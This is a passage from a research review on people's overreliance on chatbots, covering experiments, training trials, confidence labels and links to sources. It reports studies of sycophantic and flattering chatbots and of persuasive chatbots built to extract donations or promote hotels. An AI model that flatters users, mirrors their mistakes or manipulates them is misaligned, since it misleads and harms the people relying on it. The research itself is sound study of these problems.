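In Study 3, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for people without pay or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious.

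The last column below applies the same break-even calculation to each group.

| Group | Right without the chatbot | Right when the chatbot was right | Right when the chatbot was wrong | Chatbot accuracy needed to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

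Pay and feedback helped people most when they worked without the chatbot, so it had to be right more often to improve their results. With a chatbot that was wrong half the time, they did about as well as without it. When they asked it for an answer and the answer was wrong, they still followed it more than half the time. The same people received both pay and feedback, so the study can't show which made the difference.

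Shaw and Nave also found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to. However, participants rated their trust after finishing the puzzles, so some may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the chatbot.

These experiments probably exaggerate some of what happens in ordinary use. The researchers chose puzzles that mislead people, and the chatbot endorsed the mistake people tend to make on each one. It was also wrong far more often than current chatbots are on everyday questions. On the other hand, anyone could have caught these errors with a little arithmetic, while people can't detect a false date or an invented court case by reasoning alone. Shaw and Nave didn't vary the error rate, so their results can't show whether people become less watchful when errors are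 rare.

### Misjudging one's own results

People could make better use of a chatbot if they knew how well they were doing with it. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do know, using 20 logic questions from the American law school entrance test. In the first study, 246 people had to send ChatGPT at least one message about each question before answering. A large group that had taken the same test without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.5 correct answers. The ChatGPT users averaged 13.0, but on average they thought they had got 16.5 right.

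The second study gives reason to doubt that AI causes this overestimation, although Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* makes that claim in its title. Fernandes and colleagues promised 452 people a small bonus for estimating their scores accurately, and some of them worked without AI. People with ChatGPT scored higher than people without it but overestimated their scores by about as much, 3.8 questions compared with 3.9.

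People were also poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. In the first study, their average confidence was 82% on right answers and 77% on wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same participant, the participant would have been more confident in the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A person who checked only the answers they felt unsure about would miss many errors.

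The finding that drew the most attention was that people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly also overestimated their scores more. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, said in Aalto University's article that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but this overstates the result. The correlation was 0.21, so differences in technical understanding accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The other two parts of the literacy questionnaire, on appraising AI critically and using it in practice, had no significant link with overestimation.

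The questionnaire also relied on people's own ratings, and someone who overrates their test score may overrate their knowledge of AI too. Fernandes and colleagues didn't give the questionnaire to the group that worked without AI, so they couldn't check whether the same link appears without a chatbot. The result is weak evidence that learning about AI makes anyone's judgment worse, but it is a good reason not to treat people's confidence in their AI skills as evidence of those skills.

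The participants also lost points by not trusting ChatGPT enough. ChatGPT averaged 13.65 on its own, slightly more than the people using it. Fernandes and colleagues grouped participants by how they described their approach. The 145 people who relied on ChatGPT heavily, often pasting in the question and accepting the reply, averaged 13.0. The 53 who worked out their own answers and used ChatGPT to verify them averaged 10.5. The group averages don't quite match the overall average, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the more careful approach clearly didn't produce better scores. On questions that ChatGPT answers better than most people do, keeping one's own answer can lower one's score.

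*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a study in which members of the public used leading models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. These participants identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their usual sources. A model's test score can therefore be a poor guide to how well its users will do.

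### Who checks

Participants in the puzzle experiments could check an answer against little besides their own reasoning, whereas ordinary users can check another web page. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism, or recognizing that an answer may be wrong, from verification and reliance. They class only six of the 18 studies in their review as examining verification and two as examining scepticism. Most researchers therefore know what people decided but have to guess whether they doubted the answer first.

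*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) directly observed how people check a chatbot's answers. The study gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the six answers were wrong. One question asked which individual man-eating animal has killed the most people, and the chatbot answered the mosquito when the correct answer was a famous tigress. Participants could question the chatbot, press a web search button or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

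Most people either always checked the chatbot's answers or never did. Of 199 people, 82 opened pages other than chatbots and AI summaries on all six questions, 63 did so on none, and 54 did so on some. People were no more likely to open these pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They checked more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but this suspicion led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

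People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere. They were more likely to message the chatbot that had answered, which is a far less independent check. However, they rated their trust after the task, as in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

The chatbot was instructed to provide links with its answers, but those links made up only 1% of the non-AI pages people opened. Most people preferred to run their own search, which the button made easy. OpenAI's and Anthropic's advice to open the cited pages may therefore be sound but rarely followed, at least when a search takes one click.

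Visiting more non-AI pages didn't predict more accurate answers, partly because Yazan and colleagues chose questions where online sources conflict or don't quite fit the question. Some pages repeat the chatbot's mistake, and a reader who stops at the first one may think they have confirmed the answer. For a simpler question, such as a museum's opening hours, one visit to the right page would probably be enough.

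People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest doing so to reduce reliance on a single chatbot. But participants were no more accurate on the questions where they used more AI sources, so the people who tend to consult several tools may just be better at this kind of task.

In this study, people who said they were more familiar with AI terms didn't check more often, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. This is more encouraging than what Fernandes and colleagues found, but the two results are compatible, since a person can be better than average at catching errors and still overestimate how many they catch.

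Yazan and colleagues also gave half of the participants a warmer chatbot that used emojis and began with "Amazing question!". People agreed with its wrong answers more often than with those of the neutral chatbot, although their accuracy wasn't significantly lower. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's warmth when they explained how they decided whether to trust it.

Participants in this experiment probably checked more than people usually do. They earned a little money for accuracy, had a search button available and knew that software was recording their browsing. Many others dropped out at the start, mainly because they would have had to install a browser extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

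### What overreliance looks like on the screen

In the experiment where they planted falsehoods in a chatbot's replies, Liu and colleagues also logged the 77 participants' clicks, scrolling, typing and copying. They used software to group similar sequences of these actions, each lasting up to a minute. They then looked for sequences that were more common among people whose work contained many of the planted errors, or among those whose work contained few.

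| Task | People with high overreliance | People with low overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | Pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing it | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Summarizing an article | Scrolled broadly and pasted a long passage at the end | Went to particular places in the text and made small changes |
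| Ranking survival items in a quiz | Went back to the chatbot for each item | Read its reply, then ranked the items themselves |

People who overrelied less on the chatbot also tended to read the instructions for the summary and the trip before using it. One said they started with a rough outline in mind. This gives a person something to compare the chatbot's answer with.

The kind of help people asked for may have mattered too. In the quiz about surviving on the moon, one participant with low overreliance asked about conditions there and how each item could be used, then ranked the items themselves. Another, with high overreliance, asked the chatbot to turn its explanation into a ranked list and copied it. People who ask for information still have to make the decision themselves, so they may notice when something doesn't fit.

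Some participants with high overreliance paused for a long time during the quiz, typed and deleted text in the chat, and then accepted the chatbot's answer anyway. They seem to have been sceptical without verifying, in Blanchard and colleagues' terms, and doubt alone didn't protect them. This pattern is based on about nine people, so the evidence is only tentative.

These behaviors are warning signs, but they may not cause the errors. Anyone who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes the errors in it, so the link between copying and planted errors is partly automatic. Each pattern appeared in only one or two of the three tasks. Someone who pastes a chatbot's paragraph and then checks every sentence is working carefully, even if the first few seconds look careless.

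### What people say about checking

Surveys cover far more people than these experiments, but they record what people remember and are willing to admit. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). The school's *Media and Events* page reports that more than 32,000 of them were workers, 58% of whom said they intentionally used AI at work.

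In the survey's Australian results (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025), 57% of the workers who answered said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy, and 59% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

The 57% would include both someone who never checks AI output and someone who once pasted an unchecked AI summary into a routine email, so it isn't the share of workers who habitually don't check. The answers are about two years old, so they describe people using weaker models than today's.

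Different questions about checking can produce very different figures for the same people. About half of the people in Anthropic's interviews described checking a chatbot's work. A person could truthfully say that and also say in a survey that they had once relied on an answer without checking it. Neither reply shows what share of the chatbot's answers they check.

The experiment by Yazan and colleagues allows a rough comparison between what people say and what they do. When asked afterwards how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 of the 199 participants said they checked in some circumstances, and 33 said they always checked. According to the browser records, 82 people opened non-AI pages on every question and only 54 did so on some. Part of the difference arises because the open-ended question didn't ask how often people checked, and because some people checked with other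 AI tools. Even so, many participants seem to have described themselves as more selective than they were.

Companies can see what happens in a conversation, but people do much of their checking elsewhere. Anthropic's study of 9,830 conversations with Claude found that users were slightly less likely to check facts when Claude produced a document or code, but Anthropic couldn't see whether they checked later. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the most common number of messages to the chatbot was zero, so the chat logs would have missed most of the checking that people did on other websites.

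Court cases provide evidence from real work with serious consequences. Blanchard and colleagues report that courts in several jurisdictions have punished lawyers for filings with AI-invented citations. The courts faulted the lawyers for failing to verify their work and didn't accept the tool's error as an excuse. Organizations that provide a chatbot can also be held responsible for its errors. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

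Counting court filings that contain invented citations can show that lawyers still submit them, but not how often lawyers fail to check. The count leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and those a lawyer removed before filing. It could rise even if the average lawyer has become more careful, because more lawyers use AI or because judges and opposing lawyers have started looking for invented cases. To estimate how often lawyers miss these errors, researchers would need to look up every citation in a random sample of filings written with AI.

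## Does training make people's trust more accurate?

A lesson about AI can make people accept fewer wrong answers just by making them accept fewer answers overall. To tell whether it made their trust more accurate, researchers must also measure how often people accept right answers. Since 2023, researchers have tested short texts, workshops, videos and a game on pupils, office workers and doctors, but only some studies measured acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

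### Caution and discrimination

Suppose someone accepts 80% of a chatbot's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The 20-point gap is a simple measure of discrimination, or how well the person tells right answers from wrong ones. If they accept 60% and 40% after a lesson, they have become more cautious, but the gap is the same. If they still accept 80% of the right answers but only 40% of the wrong ones, they have become better at spotting errors.

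Psychologists often use a slightly different measure called d′ ("d-prime"). If H is the share of right answers a person accepts and F is the share of wrong ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Someone who accepts answers at random has a d′ of zero, however many they accept. In the example, d′ starts at 0.59. It drops slightly to 0.51 if the person only becomes more cautious, and rises to 1.09 if they get better at spotting errors.

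Caution is easier to teach than the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A reader who learns that chatbots invent things has a reason to doubt every answer but no way to know which are wrong. To help people tell them apart, a lesson has to teach a sign that is more common in wrong answers, such as an obscure fact the model didn't look up, or get people to check the answers.

### Four minutes of reading

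*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a short text on 36 pupils in their last year of high school in Estonia. Nineteen spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading about how ChatGPT predicts text, what it gets wrong and how to use it well, with screenshots of real mistakes. The other 17 read only a general introduction, which took an average of 0.9 minutes.

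The pupils then saw eight math puzzles meant for 7th and 8th graders, each with a screenshot of GPT-4o's answer. Four of the answers were wrong. For each puzzle, pupils could use GPT-4o's answer or choose from four others.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 points |
| Full text | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 points |

Pupils who read the full text rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% in the other group. They also accepted somewhat fewer wrong answers, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The gap became smaller, but with so few pupils this may be due to chance.

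The paper's title overstates the evidence about wrong answers. The 95% confidence interval for the change in their acceptance, calculated from the published averages, runs from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13. A trial would need about 250 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of seven points. The increase in rejected right answers is better supported, but its interval is also wide, from about 2 to 33 points.

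Puppart and Aru considered whether their text had made pupils averse to ChatGPT in general. They thought this fitted the data poorly, because a general aversion should also have reduced acceptance of wrong answers. But acceptance of wrong answers did fall, and the trial was too small to show whether the fall was due to chance. Over all eight puzzles, pupils accepted 68% of the answers after the introduction and 56% after the full text, which is consistent with general caution.

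The time pupils took supports the same conclusion. Those who spent longer on the wrong answers accepted fewer of them, which Puppart and Aru connect with slower, more careful thinking. But those who spent longer on the right answers also rejected more of them.

Pupils who rejected a wrong answer usually didn't find the right one. Across the two groups, pupils rejected a wrong answer 69 times and then solved the puzzle in 22 of those cases. That is 32%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four remaining options. Some of ChatGPT's mistakes were glaring. In one puzzle, it calculated that an object weighed −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils accepted its conclusion.

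Suppose the text had the same effects on people using a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, and they went without any answer they rejected. Out of 1,000 answers, they would lose about 159 right ones and avoid about seven wrong ones. The text would benefit them overall only if a wrong answer harmed them over 22 times as much as a right one helped them. Even if the text cut acceptance of wrong answers by 27 points, the most favorable figure in the interval, a wrong answer would have to harm them about six times as much as a right one helped.

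An earlier trial had a better result. In *A short-form AI literacy intervention can reduce over-reliance on AI* (2023), Morrill and Noetel tested a five-minute text. According to Puppart and Aru, people who read the text made fewer errors of both kinds. The texts in the two trials were about equally short, so length can't explain the difference. Morrill and Noetel studied university students rather than school pupils, and Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated AI systems in earlier experiments.

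Comparing people who already know about AI with people who don't can't replace such trials. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study in which Jacobs and colleagues had clinicians choose treatments. Those who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to pick a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who were "extremely familiar". But the two groups probably differed in other ways too, and the recommended treatment may have been the right one.

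### Two hours with practice

Practice may help people act usefully on their doubts. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French middle school, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop covered how language models produce text and why a fluent answer may be wrong. In small groups, the pupils then practised predicting whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, trying it, judging the result and revising the prompt if necessary.

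Two days later, all 116 pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which the pupils could use or replace. Half of the suggested prompts left out information the chatbot needed, but the pupils didn't know this.

| | Complete prompts accepted | Incomplete prompts accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No workshop | 79.2% | 66.7% | 12.5 points |
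| Workshop | 74.4% | 51.5% | 22.9 points |

Here the gap nearly doubled, whereas it shrank among the Estonian pupils. However, the difference in d′ (0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it) wasn't statistically significant. And d′ here measures how well pupils judged prompts. Someone who can see that a question lacks a detail may still believe a false answer to a complete one.

The clearest change was that pupils from the workshop asked a follow-up question after 59.2% of incomplete prompts, compared with 27.9% for the others. Their judgments of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also depended more on whether the prompt had been complete. Their final answers scored 11.4 out of 20 on average, about one point more than the other group's.

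Pupils who had not taken the workshop got worse results when they replaced a complete prompt with their own than when they kept it. Workshop pupils did not, perhaps because they had learned what a prompt needs to contain. The workshop therefore has an advantage over a bare warning, which may lead people to discard something good without being able to replace it.

Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. They also had to leave out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. If weaker pupils were more likely to be absent, the workshop would look more effective than it was.

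Pupils also rated their own knowledge and opinions of AI. These ratings had almost no correlation with their scores (r = 0.01), so the ratings would have been a poor way to evaluate the workshop.

### Lessons in prompting

Many popular guides spend more time on writing prompts than on judging the replies. The best-known test of such instruction is a 2023 experiment with more than 700 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Mollick helped run the experiment, which introduced the "jagged frontier". Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and an overview of how to use it.

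The researchers chose one task that GPT-4 could do well, proposing a new shoe and planning its launch. They designed the other task so that GPT-4 would make a mistake. For that task, consultants read interviews and financial data about a company's three brands and advised its chief executive which one to invest in. The table compares the results with those from working without AI, as reported in Somers's *How generative AI can boost highly skilled workers’ productivity*.

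| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|
| New shoe | 38% better | 42.5% better |
| Choice of brand | 13 points less accurate | 24 points less accurate |

Consultants given the overview did slightly better work on tasks GPT-4 was good at and clearly worse work on tasks it was bad at. They seem to have relied on GPT-4 more, whereas pupils in Estonia who read about ChatGPT's limitations seem to have relied on it less, whether it was right or wrong. Neither lesson appears to have helped people tell when to rely on the model.

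The evidence about the overview is weaker than it looks in the table. If the researchers divided the consultants evenly, each group on the brand task had about 120 people, and an 11-point difference between groups of that size is borderline evidence. The result also comes from a single task and from GPT-4, which is now obsolete. A current model might well choose the right brand, but people would face the same problem on tasks that current models get wrong.

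BCG's research arm, the Henderson Institute, reported that consultants using GPT-4 did 23% worse on the brand task, while Somers gives an average drop of 19 percentage points. The two figures are consistent if about 83% of the consultants without AI chose the right brand.

In Axios' *How AI can put mistakes into overdrive* (2023), BCG analysts said that even participants who had been warned about wrong answers from GPT-4 "did not challenge its output". Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, the paper's lead author, told Somers that people would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the AI. Participants who used GPT-4 also justified their recommendations better in their memos, even when the recommendations were wrong. An executive who judged a memo by its reasoning could therefore have found the wrong advice more convincing.

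A prompting lesson can also target a particular weakness. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) taught 60 people with little chatbot experience to guard against a chatbot's tendency to agree with them. Participants ranked items by how useful they would be in an imaginary emergency, first alone and then in a final version after discussing their ranking with GPT-4o. They did this twice before the lesson and twice after it.

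All 60 participants watched a short video about AI and sycophancy. A second video taught 28 of them five general rules for clear prompts. The other 32 learned more about sycophancy and five ways to counter it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and asking for evidence.

After the sycophancy lesson, GPT-4o became much less likely to rank a person's mistaken choices in the same positions as the person had. But it still repeated those choices about as often, and neither lesson detectably improved people's final rankings. By one related measure, GPT-4o had copied the sycophancy group more closely to begin with, so some of the later decrease may just be a return to normal. The first video had also told both groups about sycophancy, so the comparison only measures the effect of the extra instruction.

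Koyuturk and colleagues also found that people with worse initial rankings got worse advice. So people who work out an answer first have good reason not to share it with the chatbot until the chatbot has given its own.

### Learning how a model works

Many courses explain how developers train language models, on the theory that people who understand the process will judge the results better. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turned this explanation into a game. Players acted as a model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and picked which of two acceptable replies would earn a higher reward, while an on-screen score showed how they were doing. The game also included examples of how models persuade people.

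The game was played by 141 people, while 133 others watched a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to a persuasive chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money without naming a specific cause, or recommended hotels while promoting some as "Featured".

The odds that the chatbot succeeded were 42% lower among the players. A 42% reduction in odds corresponds to a smaller reduction in the share of people persuaded. For example, if the chatbot had persuaded half of those who watched the video, it would have persuaded about 37% of the players. The confidence interval runs from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds, so the true effect could be very small.

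Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in both groups, so a general loss of trust can't explain why the players were harder to persuade. Fan and colleagues suggest that trust fell in both groups because the game and the history video each covered AI's limitations.

It is less clear that the players became more discerning. The chatbot persuaded fewer of them in all three situations, including the request from a real charity. Among people who paid, the players gave more on average to the charity ($71.81 compared with $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no specific cause ($43.18 compared with $60.82). Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that the players treated the requests differently. But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the game may have changed who refused. The decision to give to charity also has no right or wrong answer, so the experiment can't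 show whether the game would help someone spot a false statement.

Describing an AI system differently can change what people believe about it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), 470 people watched short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that the models could have intentions or remember things. A follow-up with 604 people confirmed this but found mixed effects on how much participants relied on a model's answers to factual questions. Guides that compare AI to a co-worker may therefore change what readers think AI is without consistently changing how much they trust its answers.

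### Doctors with 20 hours of training

Much longer training doesn't make people immune to a chatbot's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

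The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual sources, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other half. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other half.

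If the scores cover all six cases, they understate the effect of a flawed recommendation, because three of the six recommendations were sound. If the doctors did as well on those three as the other group did, they would have averaged only about 62% on the cases with errors, about 23 points lower than with sound advice.

The trial shows that trained doctors are still vulnerable to flawed advice, but not whether the training helped, because every doctor in it had been trained. Untrained doctors might have lost twice as many points, or the same number. To measure the training's effect, the researchers would have needed to give both flawed and sound advice to trained and untrained doctors.

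*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which reports an earlier trial in Pakistan, overstates the evidence for training. All 58 doctors in the trial had received AI training, and the researchers randomized who could use a model. Those who could consult one scored 71.4%, while those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The paper concludes that this result shows a critical need for AI education, but the trial included no untrained doctors, so the result shows only how much the model helped trained ones.

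Doctors gained much less from using a model in an American trial that didn't include such a course, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Those with a model scored 76% and those without one scored 74%, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Training may not explain the larger gain in Pakistan, because the two trials differed in other ways. Without a model, the American doctors scored far higher than those in Pakistan, so they had much less to gain from one. They also had 15 minutes less for the cases.

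The model alone did better than the doctors who used it, by 11.5 points in Pakistan and about 14 in the United States. Even trained doctors therefore seem to have passed up a lot of good advice and accepted some bad advice. A course that taught them only to be more suspicious could lead them to pass up more good advice.

### Length, feedback and time

The trials differ in so many ways that they can't show how long a lesson needs to be.

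| Trial | People | Lesson | Comparison | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | 36 | Text of about 4 minutes | Shorter, general text | Right after the lesson |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | 60 | Two videos, the second on sycophancy | Second video on general prompting | Right after the lesson |
| Fan and colleagues | 274 | Role-playing game | Video on the history of AI | Right after the lesson |
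| Clerc and colleagues | 116 | Two-hour workshop | No workshop | Two days later |
| Flawed advice to doctors in Pakistan | 44 | 20 hours of training | None without training | After the training |

The two-hour workshop had more promising results than the four-minute text, but it also included practice, used different tasks and measured judgments of prompts. Researchers would have to teach the same material for different amounts of time to learn the effect of length.

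Practice with feedback probably matters more than the length of the training. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers, without rejecting more of the right ones, when they received pay and immediate feedback. They weren't given a lesson, and the pay may have mattered more than the feedback, but the result shows that people can get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

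*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) argues that learners need to be fooled by an AI at least once. It bases this on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. McGuire found that people resist persuasion better if they have already seen a weak version of the opposing argument and worked out a reply. More recently, researchers showed YouTube users 90-second videos about tricks such as scapegoating and false dichotomies, and the users became better at recognizing manipulation.

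The comparison with chatbots has a weakness. People can learn to recognize scapegoating because it looks much the same each time. Someone fooled by an invented birthday could learn to look birthdays up, but couldn't learn to recognize the next false one just by reading it.

In his online courses, Komissarov has learners decide whether to accept an AI's output, verify it or take it to an expert. He noticed that students trusted the AI at first, became frustrated when it failed, and ended up trusting it for some tasks but not others. He describes these as informal observations and says that his use of inoculation theory for AI is untested. He had no comparison group, so he can't tell how much of the change came from his teaching. People who use AI for several weeks would learn something about its failures anyway.

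None of the trials in the table tested a course from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. A company could test its course fairly cheaply by letting a random half of the people who sign up start now and the rest a month later. Before the second group started, both groups would judge the same set of answers, some right and some wrong, with time to look things up. A trial with even 1% of the learners on Google's AI Essentials could detect far smaller differences than the Estonian trial could.

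A test right after a lesson also can't show whether people will still check answers a month later. A trial in Chongqing, China, which ended in August 2026, was designed to address part of this problem. According to the AEA RCT Registry, it enrolled 480 vocational students in 24 classes and gave some of them step-by-step support for evaluating AI advice in four weekly 45-minute sessions. The researchers gradually withdrew the support, then tested whether students still followed the steps without it. They assigned whole classes to each condition, six per condition, so the trial is less precise than one that assigned 480 students individually.

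Lessons that use real mistakes also need updating as models improve. The Estonian pupils saw GPT-4o fail at puzzles for 13-year-olds, which current models would rarely do. Learning to spot errors such as objects with negative weights would prepare someone well for the chatbots of 2024, but they would need different practice to notice when a model cites a real source that doesn't support its claim.

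## What reduces overreliance apart from training?

Readers have to remember a guide's advice when they look at a chatbot's answer, perhaps months later. A change to the chatbot itself reaches all its users, including those who have never opened a guide. Companies can show how confident a model is, link to its sources or make people think before they see its answer. Employers can change who reviews AI work and how much time they get. As with lessons, researchers need to measure how these changes affect people's response to right answers as well as wrong ones.

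### Confidence labels

A confidence label should help people decide which answers to check. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles. For each puzzle, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer with a high, medium or low confidence label, and then answered again. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on ten of the puzzles and chose its labels in advance.

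The label was accurate on eight puzzles, meaning it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. People's accuracy on those puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the AI's answer. It rose by only 2 points, which could be chance, on seven others where the label was backwards.

The backwards labels made people accept more wrong answers and reject more right ones. The shares below are rough conversions from the odds the paper reports. When people started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, they ended up wrong about an eighth of the time if the label was low and about a third of the time if it was high. When they started with a wrong answer and the AI gave the right one, they failed to adopt it a little over a third of the time if the label was high and more than four-fifths of the time if it was low.

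The accurate labels in the experiment separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, which is much better than the "well-calibrated" that Fregosi and colleagues call them. No chatbot can do this, so the 20-point gain is closer to an upper limit than a prediction for real chatbots. The two sets of puzzles may also have differed in difficulty. Every puzzle had a label, so the experiment didn't test how people would have done without any.

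Participants saw a mix of accurate and backwards labels. The label was accurate on only eight of the 15 puzzles labeled high or low, but it still had a large effect on what people did.

People also disagree about what a confidence figure means. Some of the eight chatbot users interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from its source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

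The same researchers then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, high confidence raised the average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77 out of 5. Correct answers were rated higher than wrong ones by almost exactly the same amount. The researchers had assigned the indicators at random, so people gave about as much weight to a meaningless label as to the content of the answer. One of the wrong answers recommended a starting dose of the drug that was five times too high. However, the study did not measure whether people would have acted on the answers.

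### Putting doubt into words

A chatbot's answer can also include words that express doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers with different openings.

| Opening words | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, so each may come from only about 25 judgments. The difference between the second and third rows could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the first and last rows could not.

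In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, though the effect depended on the exact wording (summarized in Welzel and Vincent, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, 2026).

Hedging helps only if the chatbot hedges more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, and it hedges on half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones. People who ignored every hedged answer would avoid 50 errors but lose 90 right answers. If they looked up the 140 hedged answers instead, they could find the 50 errors among them and keep the 90 right answers. Looking up 140 answers at random would find only about 14 errors.

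Another method is to highlight the words a model was least certain about. Bo and colleagues tested this on law school entrance questions. When the advice differed from a person's first answer, highlighting cut reliance on bad advice from 56% to 38%. Reliance on good advice also fell, from 66% to 52%, although that drop wasn't statistically significant. People rated the highlighted advice worse than plain advice and took longer over it. A plain disclaimer did better than highlighting on these questions, but the disclaimer gave no clear benefit when people estimated the number of beans in a jar.

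### Explanations and links

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared explanations with links to sources. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each came with a right or wrong chatbot answer that had a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither.

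| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People often accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own, so the useful comparison is between rows. Explanations made people accept more of both right and wrong answers. Links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which few other changes have done.

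Links helped even though people opened one on only about a quarter of the questions that had them. When the chatbot gave no explanation, people spent about 11 seconds longer with links if its answer was right and 30 seconds longer if it was wrong. They probably spent some of that extra time resolving conflicts, since 45 participants wrote that they had rejected the chatbot's answer when it disagreed with the sources. People also rated answers with links higher, so a company could add them without annoying its users.

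Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the most realistic comparison is between an explanation alone and an explanation with links. Adding links lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about six percentage points, but people still accepted more than three-quarters of them. The links were unusually good, leading to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, so poorer links would probably help less.

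Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People relied less on wrong answers with such contradictions. Kim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could highlight them, but this wouldn't help with false explanations that are consistent.

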